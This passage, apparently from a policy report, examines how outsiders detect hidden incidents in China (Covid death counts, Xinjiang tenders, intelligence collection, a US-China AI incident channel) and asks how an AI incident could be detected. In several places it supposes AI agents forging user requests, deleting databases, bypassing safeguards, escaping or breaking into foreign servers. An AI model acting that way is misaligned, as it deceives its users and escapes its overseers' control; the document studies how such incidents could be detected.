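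A foreign safety institute that heard a rumour could therefore call someone. But that person would be a professor or a policy adviser, who might know no more about an incident at DeepSeek than the newspapers had reported, and who would need good relations with the government to keep the job. Gao's call to Redfield shows that a counterpart may add little. Zhang was a professor too, but the hospital had sent him a sample because it needed his laboratory. AI developers can read their own logs, so they have little reason to send them to a university.

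Friends at the developers would know more, but there may be fewer of them than the overall figures suggest. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were advising leading Chinese AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might divulge confidential information about China's progress, or that American authorities might detain them as a bargaining chip. They could still go, but had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, describe whom they had met. This requirement gives researchers a strong reason to avoid sensitive subjects when talking to people abroad. Outsiders can also meet them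 at conferences in places such as Singapore, though colleagues from the same company may be within earshot.

Some people in the industry still talk to outsiders. For its September 2026 review, Reuters interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with Chinese AI companies. According to The Straits Times, a foreign diplomat passed on the internet regulator's view that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three to six months behind its leading American rivals. Contacts like these do provide information about capabilities, which people in the industry discuss all the time. The Reuters review found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself.

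### A doctor's patients and an engineer's log

Doctors in Wuhan and Beijing could learn of the outbreaks without being near the first case, because an infectious disease brings patients to several hospitals. Doctors who have never met see the same illness and can compare notes. Ai learnt from a classmate at another hospital that people were worried about the market, and Jakes could check Jiang's account with a stranger's relative. Doctors also have to report unexplained cases as part of their work, and many feel responsible for patients they have not yet seen. Jiang called this "the most rudimentary standards" of his profession.

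An engineer who finds that an agent has forged user requests during training may be the only person to have read that part of the log. Nobody at another company has seen it, so a journalist could not confirm the story as Jakes did. The engineer has no patient to protect and can reasonably believe that fixing the bug is enough. Engineers have no long-standing professional habit of reporting such incidents outside the company, and whistleblower protection covers at most reports to the authorities.

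The comparison becomes less unfavourable if the behaviour recurs. Developers train agents in similar ways, so engineers at several companies may run into the same trick within a few months. One of them might well ask a former classmate at a rival company whether its agents do this too, just as Ai's classmate asked about the market. Asking breaks fewer rules than leaking a log, and the question could spread between chat groups until it reached someone abroad. Cunnion's post to ProMED was also only a question, and he had no patient, document or contact in China of his own.

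## Hospital, death and procurement records

An incident can alter routine records even if nobody who knows about it talks. Crematoria handle more bodies, relatives look up funeral parlours online, and a county government orders a wall and cameras for what it calls a training centre. The people who keep these records seldom have foreigners in mind. Outsiders who have the same record for earlier years can estimate what would be normal and treat the difference as a trace of the incident. For deaths, epidemiologists call this difference excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from all causes during a crisis minus the number expected without it.

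### Deaths after the end of zero-Covid

China dropped its strict Covid controls on 7 December 2022. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about nine in ten people caught the virus between mid-December and mid-January. The wave was obvious, but the death toll was much less clear. For five weeks the government counted only people who had died of respiratory failure caused by the virus, and it announced a few dozen deaths. On 14 January 2023 it raised the figure to about 60,000 deaths in hospitals since early December. By 9 February the count had reached 83,150, according to *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023). It left out anyone who had died at home.

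Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, used obituaries and internet searches to estimate excess deaths. They began with obituaries from Peking University and Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology in the north-east, which together had about 47,000 current and retired staff. Each university publishes an online obituary for every current or retired employee who dies, whatever their job, usually within three days. The two Beijing universities recorded 130 deaths in December 2022, five times the expected number, and 42 in January 2023, 56 per cent above the expected number. Harbin recorded 12 deaths in December and 19 in January, when about three a month would have been normal.

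To separate the wave from slower changes, such as an ageing staff, the team fitted the monthly deaths since January 2016 to a model:

ln(expected deaths) = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × pandemic + β₃ × reopening + ln(staff)

"Pandemic" is 0 before January 2020 and 1 from then on, and "reopening" is 0 before December 2022 and 1 from then on. β₁ measures the long-term trend, and β₂ measures the change during the years of strict controls. When the controls ended, deaths rose by a factor of e^β₃.

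Three universities cannot represent a country, so the team looked for something that it could measure everywhere. It took the daily volume of searches on Baidu for "funeral parlour", "cremation", "crematorium" and "burial" in each province. In Beijing and in Heilongjiang, Harbin's province, the rise in searches closely tracked the rise in deaths, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Search terms unrelated to the reopening showed no such jump. Xiao and colleagues then assumed that the same proportion held in the rest of China:

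rise in deaths in a province = rise in deaths in the reference region × (rise in searches in the province ÷ rise in searches in the reference region)

If searches rose by 200 per cent in Beijing and by 100 per cent in another province, the estimated percentage rise in deaths in that province is half of Beijing's. Multiplying that rise by the province's expected deaths gives the excess. Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, would normally have had about 53,000 deaths among people aged 30 and over in those two months. Its estimated rise of 174 per cent means about 92,000 extra deaths.

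The provincial estimates add up to 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.71 million to 4.43 million. Even the lower bound is almost nine times the roughly 81,000 hospital deaths that China had reported by 30 January. The interval is wide partly because the whole calculation depends on 203 obituaries.

### Objections, and a check from Shanghai

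Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that university staff are older than the general population, which would push the estimate up, and better off, which would push it down. A reader objected in a comment on their article that a campus outbreak can be much more explosive than one in the general population, and that deaths at the universities had jumped far more than searches had. The search data also have weaknesses. Fung and colleagues point out that the poorest people use the internet least and that Baidu's share of the search market rose from 61 to 65 per cent between December and January. People may also have looked up crematoria after seeing videos of the queues outside, which a check with unrelated search terms cannot rule out.

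Fung and colleagues rated seven studies of the wave for risk of bias on a ten-point scale. All five studies in English, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, scored below six, which means a high risk. Fung and colleagues also link the high estimate in the Xiao study to a low number of expected deaths. A low number would raise the estimate in a study that subtracts expected deaths from an estimated total. But Xiao and colleagues multiplied expected deaths by a percentage, so a higher number would have raised their estimate.

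The two Chinese-language studies in the review scored ten out of ten because they used official death registers for parts of Shanghai. In a town of 66,703 people, 317 residents died in December and January, against an expected 125, an excess of 154 per cent. In one district, the excess was 174 per cent between 7 December and 23 February. The studies name neither place. Xiao and colleagues, who had no access to such registers, had put Shanghai's excess at 176 per cent. The periods and baselines differ, but the similar figures are good evidence that their method can get the scale right. They are little evidence of how well it works in villages in Guizhou, because Shanghai is a rich city where almost everyone is online.

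Other researchers estimated the national total from different data. Huang, Li and Yin used Baidu searches alone. Raphson and Lipsitch counted obituaries of members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Jha and colleagues surveyed families about deaths among their relatives. *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China's Zero-COVID Exit*, from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy, describes an estimate based on the death notices of more than 10,000 prominent people, such as delegates to People's Congresses.

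| Study | What the researchers counted | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and Yin | Baidu searches about mourning and funerals, December to February | 0.71 million |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | Obituaries of senior engineers, December and January, cities only | 0.92 million (0.43–1.45 million) |
| Jha and colleagues | Deaths that families reported in a survey, December and January | 1.35 million |
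| Xiao and colleagues | University obituaries and Baidu searches, December and January, ages 30 and over | 1.87 million (0.71–4.43 million) |
| SCCEI | Death notices of prominent people after the controls ended | 1.44–2.56 million |

The highest central estimates are more than twice the lowest, but all five are at least eight times the official hospital count. Excess deaths include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, so they should differ somewhat from the hospital count. The main dissent comes from Ioannidis and colleagues, who applied death rates among infected people in Hong Kong and South Korea to China and projected 153,000 to 249,000 Covid deaths, still roughly two to three times the official figure. These estimates come from people without access to internal data, unlike the minutes leaked in December 2022, which recorded what officials believed about infections.

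### Cremations in Zhejiang

On 13 July 2023, Zhejiang's civil affairs department published first-quarter statistics that included 171,000 cremations. The page was gone by 17 July, according to The Irish Times' *China deletes data on Covid-19 deaths* (2023). Radio Free Asia's *Cremations spiked by more than 70% during China's first COVID-19 wave* (2023) used a cached copy to compare the figure with earlier reports, which gave 99,000 cremations in the first quarter of 2022 and 88,300 in the first quarter of 2020. The NZ Herald, reprinting The New York Times, cites officials who say that everyone who dies in Zhejiang is cremated, so the number of cremations should be close to the number of deaths. The Chinese magazine Caixin reported the numbers on 17 July, and its article soon disappeared too.

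Muyi Xiao, Hvistendahl and Glanz observed in *Official data hinted at China's hidden COVID toll. Then it vanished* that the rise of 72,000 cremations in Zhejiang was nearly as large as the number of Covid deaths Beijing had acknowledged in the whole mainland since the pandemic began. Zhejiang has just under 5 per cent of China's population, so the same rise per person nationwide would mean about 1.5 million extra deaths, not counting December, when the wave peaked in many places. The estimate of 92,000 for Zhejiang is consistent with the cremation figures, but an exact comparison isn't possible because the estimate covers December and January and the cremation figures cover January to March.

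Satellite images had already shown the pressure on crematoria. In January 2023 CNN published images from the American company Maxar of vehicles queuing outside funeral homes in Kunming, Nanjing, Chengdu, Tangshan and Huzhou, a city in Zhejiang, and of what looked like a new parking area at a funeral home on the edge of Beijing. The images could show within days that funeral homes were unusually busy, but not how many people had died. The cremation figures gave a number, but they came half a year late and survived only because there was a copy.

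### What a tender notice contains

Chinese government bodies and public institutions, such as hospitals and universities, must advertise most large purchases made with public money. A tender notice identifies the buyer, lists the goods or building work with technical requirements, and gives a budget, a deadline and a contact. Bidders need these details to set a price, so the buyer cannot be too vague. An award notice later names the winner. About three-quarters of the military award notices collected for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) also give the price, and most list up to three of the bidders. Commercial websites copy notices from hundreds of official sites and make them searchable.

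Around April 2017, local governments in Xinjiang began to publish tenders for a new kind of facility, according to an Agence France-Presse report reproduced by China Digital Times. In May 2018, well before he obtained the Xinjiang Police Files, Adrian Zenz listed 73 of these notices, worth about 680 million yuan (108 million dollars), in *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang*. The list gives the place, date, type of facility, items and value for each notice.

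Much of the evidence was in the tenders' wording. In a 25 million yuan tender, Payzawat county sought a surrounding wall, wiring and a monitoring system for a "legal system transformation through education" centre. The city of Wusu sought beds, office furniture and a dining hall for a "centralized closed education training center", according to the table that the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published with the article. Any boarding school would buy beds, but the facilities' names, walls and guard rooms were harder to explain as those of an ordinary school. In a longer paper, which he corrected that September, Zenz (2018) found tenders from every level of government down to the village.

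Agence France-Presse later reviewed more than 1,500 public documents. According to SupChina's *Cuffs, cattle prods, and textbooks in Xinjiang* (2018), the documents showed that one department in Hotan prefecture had bought almost 2,800 cans of pepper spray, nearly as many batons, more than 1,300 pairs of handcuffs and 550 cattle prods. It was one of the departments in charge of what state television presented as vocational schools.

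The tenders were the government's own documents, and they appeared in print five months before China admitted that the centres existed. Relatives and journalists had described detentions earlier, since the summer of 2017. The tenders also gave locations, which Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, used in 2018 to find the compounds in satellite images. The images showed that the buildings described in the tenders had been built. Neither the tenders nor the images showed how many people were inside. Zenz's range of several hundred thousand to just over a million drew on other evidence, and he called such estimates speculative.

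### The dispute over PCR purchases in Hubei

In October 2021 Internet 2.0, an Australian-American cybersecurity company, tried to use tenders to work out when the Covid-19 pandemic began. It searched bidcenter.com.cn, a site that Zenz had also used, for "PCR", a technique that copies genetic material so that a laboratory can identify a pathogen, and collected 1,716 contracts from 2007 to 2019. Tarabay (2021), in *China PCR Purchases Spiked in Months Before First Known Covid Cases*, reports that spending in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, rose from 36.7 million yuan in 2018 to 67.36 million in 2019. The number of contracts rose from 89 to 135, according to The Independent. Internet 2.0 said it had "high confidence" that the pandemic had begun much earlier than China had told the WHO.

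The researchers singled out three buyers: a military hospital that bought equipment in May 2019, a district disease-control centre in Wuhan that made two purchases in September, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which bought equipment in November. They also noted that the main buyers had shifted from farm research and hospitals to disease-control bodies. As a control, they compared Hubei with other places that bought a lot of PCR equipment. Spending in those places was mostly flat, except in Beijing, where it also rose sharply.

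Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Tarabay that the data did not "add anything plus or minus", because laboratories everywhere were buying more PCR equipment. They use it for many diseases, and in 2019 China had an epidemic of African swine fever. The stated purpose of the September purchases was to prepare for the Military World Games, which Wuhan hosted that October. Yang (2026) describes exercises before the games in which Hubei's authorities rehearsed for imported cases of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and a province preparing for such cases may well buy tests. Most of the purchases that Internet 2.0 had singled out also came before the date that researchers have estimated from virus genomes for the first human case.

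The anomaly is also small enough that a few new laboratories could account for it. The Record's *New PCR test intelligence around Wuhan suggests COVID-19 was virulent earlier* gives spending of 19.1 million yuan in 2015, which implies growth of about 24 per cent a year up to 2018. On that trend Hubei would have spent roughly 46 million yuan in 2019. Actual spending was about 22 million yuan higher, or some 3 million dollars, in a province of almost 60 million people.

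David Robinson, who led the research, conceded to Tarabay that the findings were no smoking gun, and he and his co-chief executive wrote that the data did "not support any origins conclusions". China's Foreign Ministry compared the report to the study of hospital car parks in Wuhan. The comparison is fair, since both treated an increase with many possible causes as a sign of an epidemic. Zenz had less to infer because his notices named the facility, while a contract for a PCR machine does not name the disease the buyer is worried about.

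### Closing the records

Much of this work would be harder to repeat now. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, restricts the transfer of "important data" abroad, and companies that sell Chinese records have grown cautious. By the spring of 2023, Wind, a financial data company in Shanghai, had stopped giving foreign clients some details of who owns Chinese firms, and many users abroad could no longer open Qichacha, a service for searching the company register. In April 2023, CNKI, the largest database of Chinese academic work, suspended foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think tanks' studies of open Chinese data had alarmed officials and helped bring about the restrictions.

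The courts put about 19 million judgments online in 2020 and about 5 million in 2023. The civil affairs ministry left cremations out of its national figures starting with the fourth quarter of 2022, when outsiders most wanted them. In August 2023 the statistics bureau suspended the youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record, and resumed it five months later with a new method that excluded students. By May 2025 The Wall Street Journal had found that Chinese agencies had stopped publishing hundreds of data series, from land sales to soy sauce production.

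Tenders have disappeared as well. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on thousands of requests for bids from China's armed forces. It does not cite individual requests, partly because the documents are sensitive and partly because they are no longer online, so readers have to trust the group's own copies. Analysts can still study old notices they have saved, but no one can detect new incidents from a series that is no longer available.

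### What military tenders reveal about AI

In an earlier study, Georgetown's CSET examined more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies had published in 2020. It found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about one in 190. McFaul and colleagues did the same for 2023 and 2024 and found 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts. They used a list of Chinese keywords and a language model to decide whether a notice concerned AI, and a person settled cases where the two disagreed.

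The notices showed that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. Of the 338 suppliers that won two or more, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The 2,090 notices with a price totalled 535.5 million dollars, an average of about 256,000 dollars. McFaul and colleagues warn that the data leave out classified purchases and a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023.

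The requests for bids contain more technical detail. Probasco and colleagues read more than 9,000 from the same two years. The armed forces asked for software to spot intruders and trace attacks to their origin, tools to monitor mobile phones, possibly those of their own staff, and a language model to search online data for early signs of an infectious disease outbreak. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) describes requests to deploy models from some of China's leading AI developers. So an outsider can learn what kind of system a military unit wants, how much it will pay, and sometimes which developer it wants the system from. But the requests are written before the system is built, so they can't show whether it worked or what happened if it didn't.

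### Purchases after an AI incident

An organisation that lost control of an agent might need specialists to find out what the agent had done, new machines if it could no longer trust the old ones, and an outside audit to satisfy a regulator. If a city government had used the agent, some of these purchases could appear in public notices. A tender to recover a database that an "intelligent agent" had deleted would be as informative as Payzawat's wall. But a careful official would ask only for "data recovery services", and in an emergency a public body can buy from a single supplier without competition.

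Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, and the duty to advertise purchases applies only to public money and certain large construction projects. State-owned telecoms operators, public universities and government-backed laboratories do publish tenders, so procurement records reveal more about organisations that use AI models than about those that train the most advanced ones. Many responses to an AI incident also require no purchase. DeepSeek could tighten its access controls without buying anything, and no supplier would have noticed the computing time that ByteDance lost to its intern.

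Penalties may be easier to trace than purchases. Chinese law requires authorities to publish penalty decisions that have a certain social impact, and the public company register lists administrative penalties. If the internet regulator fined a developer for reporting an incident late, the register might show the decision with its date and legal basis. However, the regulator decides what counts as social impact, and the services that make the register searchable have become harder for foreigners to use.

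Epidemiologists could see the deaths of 2022 as an excess over the normal level, but observers looking for an AI incident would have no normal level to compare against. Xiao and colleagues had almost seven years of obituaries from before the reopening, which universities had published in the same way throughout, whereas companies began to give agents real work only recently, and spending on AI and its security is rising everywhere at once. Organisations also buy audits for ordinary reasons. China's cybersecurity rules require operators of important systems to have them tested every year, and the police inspection rules of October 2026 give companies with past incidents another reason to hire consultants.

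A single incident would also be small beside the normal variation in procurement. The armed forces published 1,249 AI-related award notices in the last eight months of 2024, or about 156 a month. If notices appear independently of one another, the monthly count would typically vary by about 12 in either direction by chance. Five extra contracts after an incident would be too few to notice, whereas the deaths at the Beijing universities rose fivefold. An AI incident may involve one company and a handful of suppliers, unlike an epidemic, which leads millions of people to search for the same few words. Building a baseline would start with saving tender notices as they appear, probably from a computer in China, and it would take several years to establish what a normal month looks like.

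## Foreign intelligence services

Foreign intelligence services can intercept calls, copy files from a server, recruit an employee and run sensors that nobody else owns, so they do not depend on records that a Chinese company or county publishes. They detect events that private observers cannot, but they seldom tell the public, and when they do, they usually withhold the evidence.

### What states can collect, and why they keep quiet

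A service that taps a cable or a satellite link can record calls and messages. Encryption makes much of this material unreadable, so services also break into the phones and servers that hold the messages in plain text. Private hackers do the same, as the Xinjiang Police Files showed, but a state can stay inside a network for years, and its staff do not risk prosecution at home.

Recruited sources can explain what a document means and who ordered it, at great risk to themselves. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Classified sensors are often sharper than commercial ones. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad. Analysts estimated its resolution at about 10 centimetres, compared with about 30 centimetres for the best commercial images at the time.

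An intelligence service that reveals what it knows may lose the source of that information. In 1983 the Soviet Union denied shooting down a South Korean airliner, then admitted it after the United States played recordings that Japan had made of the fighter pilot's radio at the United Nations. Soviet forces reportedly changed their radio procedures afterwards. Governments may also stay silent to avoid a quarrel during trade talks, or let anonymous officials talk to a newspaper, as they did about the submarine at Wuchang.

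The service is often unsure. American agencies attach a confidence level to each judgement. High confidence means good information from several sources, moderate confidence means plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means information that is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability. An agency can therefore judge an explanation the most likely one but have low confidence in that judgement.

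Outsiders usually cannot check a government's intelligence claims, because the evidence that would persuade them stays secret. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He relied mainly on one defector, who later admitted making the story up.

### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also accused Beijing of preparing further tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). He said that China had hidden its activities by "decoupling" (TWZ, *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, 2026). Decoupling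 means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy enters the rock as seismic waves.

Later that month Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave some of the evidence. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* reports that he cited a magnitude 2.75 event that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had detected that day. Yeaw argued that it was a single explosion, not an earthquake or mining.

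The station belongs to the network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors for nuclear tests. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test explosion at that time. After Yeaw's disclosure, he confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He said that the network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that these events were far below that, so the data alone could not establish their cause.

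A rough calculation shows how little the magnitude settles. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use the formula

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in thousands of tons. For m = 2.75, Y comes to about 0.005, or some 5 tons, which is no more than an ordinary chemical blast. But in American experiments in a salt cavity in the 1960s, decoupling weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. With that factor, the same reading would fit a nuclear test of nearly 400 tons. The formula comes from much larger explosions, and a cavity in hard rock would probably muffle less, so both figures are only approximate.

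Seismologists can sometimes tell an explosion from an earthquake by its waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compression waves, whereas rock slipping along a fault produces stronger shear waves. The comparison works best with clear recordings from several stations, but this signal was faint and few stations recorded it. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, examined the data and could neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear explosion. Even if the event was an explosion, it might have been chemical. Radioactive gas would show that it was nuclear, but a small test in a sealed tunnel may release none.

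Satellite images could help a little. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared the American claim with images of the test site. Images can show fresh tunnels, drilling and power lines, but nuclear states also carry out underground subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty permits these experiments, and their tunnels may look the same from above as tunnels for a nuclear test.

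China rejected the accusation and said the Americans wanted an excuse to resume their own testing, according to Newser's *US Says Nuclear Tests by China, Russia Compel It to Act* (2026). The timing made that reply somewhat more plausible. GMA News' *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing* reports that DiNanno spoke a day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired, and that he called for a new one that would include China. A political motive explains the timing of the accusation, but it has no bearing on whether the test took place.

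No other government had confirmed the claim by mid-February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). PISM infers that the American agencies were highly confident, because members of Congress with access to the secret evidence have not disputed their assessments. The inference is weak, since those members may have had other reasons to stay quiet. PISM also judges that the dispute is hard to resolve because years have passed since 2020 and there has been no on-site inspection. Nobody can demand one, because the treaty is not in force and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

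The public heard the accusation more than five and a half years after the event. The Kazakh station recorded the tremor the day it happened, but only someone who already had a reason to check that place and minute would take an interest in one so small. American officials apparently had such a reason, but they have published too little for anyone else to judge how good it was.

### Divided assessments of Covid-19

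On 8 April 2020 ABC News reported, citing two officials, that the National Center for Medical Intelligence had warned in November 2019 of a contagious disease sweeping through the Wuhan region. The centre is a US military unit that watches for health threats to troops. According to ABC, its analysts had drawn on intercepted communications and satellite images, and other officials had briefed the White House. The centre does not usually comment publicly, but its director, Colonel Shane Day, said that no such intelligence product existed. General John Hyten, the second most senior US military officer, said he had checked the intelligence from November and December and that the first signs were the public reports from China in late December.

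An intelligence agency has reasons to deny an embarrassing warning, so the denial alone proves little. But the virus genomes suggest the outbreak was at most a few weeks old by then, so it would hardly have disrupted life in a region of many millions. Nobody has produced the document either.

The agencies investigated the virus's origin and reached different conclusions. In 2021 they agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon and that Chinese officials had not known of it before the outbreak began. If the second judgement is right, the officials had nothing to disclose until late 2019.

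| Who | Most likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low (2021) |
| FBI | Laboratory accident | Moderate (2021) |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory accident, after earlier being undecided | Low (2023) |
| CIA | Undecided until January 2025, then a research-related origin | Low (2025) |
| One other agency | Undecided | None given (2023) |

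These agencies could share secret reports but still reached different answers, mostly with low confidence. The CIA said it had changed its view based on existing reporting. American intelligence also learnt that several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had been ill in autumn 2019. According to the 2023 summary of the agencies' views, this neither supported nor refuted either explanation, because the symptoms fitted many diseases.

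Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, went further in private. In March 2025 *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that in 2020 it had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 per cent, drawing partly on material from Chinese research institutes. Two successive governments kept the assessment secret for about five years, and the public still cannot examine the material.

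### How well governments see into Chinese AI developers

American officials have made several claims about Chinese AI developers that outsiders could not have worked out for themselves. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get around export controls. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on advanced Nvidia chips that it could not legally buy, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew.

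These claims concern chips and links to the state, the subjects that export-control officials ask about. They suggest that Washington knows something about a developer's suppliers and machines, but they do not show that anyone there would hear of an AI agent evading its controls.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes an "analytical vacuum" in American and allied AI policy. Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, found that the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after their release, and that cooperation among allies was "limited and ad hoc". He blames a fixation on American developers among Western researchers and regulators.

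Remler cannot see classified intelligence, so his evidence is mainly about what the agencies publish. But he also thinks the government has neglected classified work, and he recommends monthly meetings with close allies to share information and a secret Department of Energy programme to test Chinese models. Both would mostly improve knowledge of what released models can do. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), criminal misuse is another blind spot because Chinese companies do not report it.

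Nobody outside government knows how much money goes to watching Chinese AI. The US administration requested about 115 billion dollars for all intelligence in the 2026 fiscal year and, as usual, published almost no breakdown. William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote in early 2024 that over two years the agency had more than doubled the share of its budget devoted to China. A presidential memorandum that October made foreign operations against the American AI industry an intelligence priority. Officers following that order would look for Chinese spying on American companies and might never look for AI accidents in China. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported plans to cut about 1,200 jobs at the CIA over several years.

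### Reading the engineers' messages

The evidence of an internal AI incident is in logs and in engineers' messages to each other about them. Unless an employee leaks it, the only conventional way to get it is to break into the developer's network or a device that an engineer uses.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has spied on a Chinese technology company before, according to documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. In March 2014 Der Spiegel and The New York Times reported from these documents that the agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. It had copied e-mails, including some from the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and the source code of Huawei products. According to one internal document, the agency had so much data that it did not know what to do with it.

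Similar access to an AI developer could let a service both detect an incident and attribute it. The messages might show when an engineer noticed that an agent had forged a user's request, whether anyone had instructed it to, and what the managers decided.

But someone at the service would have to recognise the importance of the message. An analyst searching for smuggled chips or military contracts could easily overlook a short technical exchange about a strange training run. Engineers at American developers would be the best-informed people to ask, but most of them may not see the intercept. The service could also lose its access if the company changed its chat system or an engineer lost a phone.

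If the service did understand the incident, it would have strong reasons to say nothing. Perhaps six people at the company knew about it, so any public detail would reveal to the company that someone was reading its messages. The weakness in the agent might also be useful to an agency that wanted to attack systems built on the same model. The main reason to risk disclosure would be to protect people abroad, and a contained incident does not endanger them.

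That argument is stronger when lives are at stake. A 2015 directive requires American agencies to warn people, including foreigners, of an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, though officials can waive this requirement in order to protect a source. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia about a possible attack on a large gathering, and its embassy published an alert to Americans in Moscow. Two weeks later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. A government that learnt of a dangerous Chinese AI agent might issue a similarly vague alert that did not name the developer. The directive does not cover incidents that threaten nobody, such as an agent's failed attempt to bypass safeguards on a server in Hangzhou.

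### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Beijing could also tell Washington directly. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, both governments announced they had agreed to set up a channel.

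The US and Chinese descriptions were nearly identical. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese State Council's text, which uses "AI" where the White House used "SI". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "SI", but *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence".

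Neither text defined an incident or promised to tell the public about one. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times before the leaders met again in November, quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident and "who sits at each end" of the channel. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the case the channel seems best suited to, in which one country's AI agents get into the other's sensitive infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how either government could show that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

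Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country to be a likely trigger for the planned US-China AI incident channel. He told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. China's existing reporting duty may not cover a Chinese AI agent that breaks into a server in Virginia, so Beijing might not learn of such an incident and could not report it.

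A government can also decline a call even when a hotline exists. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a hotline since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The talks continued in the autumn. Bessent said on 10 November that they should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks. AsiaOne's *Trump,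 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the meeting included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Taiwanese newspaper UDN counts a September meeting between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the first round of the AI dialogue and gives 27 November as the date of the second (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the second round as scheduled. No public account has confirmed that it took place, or that either government has used the channel to report an incident.

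Intelligence could help each side test the other's honesty. If the United States had intercepted messages about a serious incident at a Chinese developer and Beijing sent no alert, American officials would know the channel did not work, though they could hardly say so without revealing how they knew.

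## Traces that AI agents leave on outside networks

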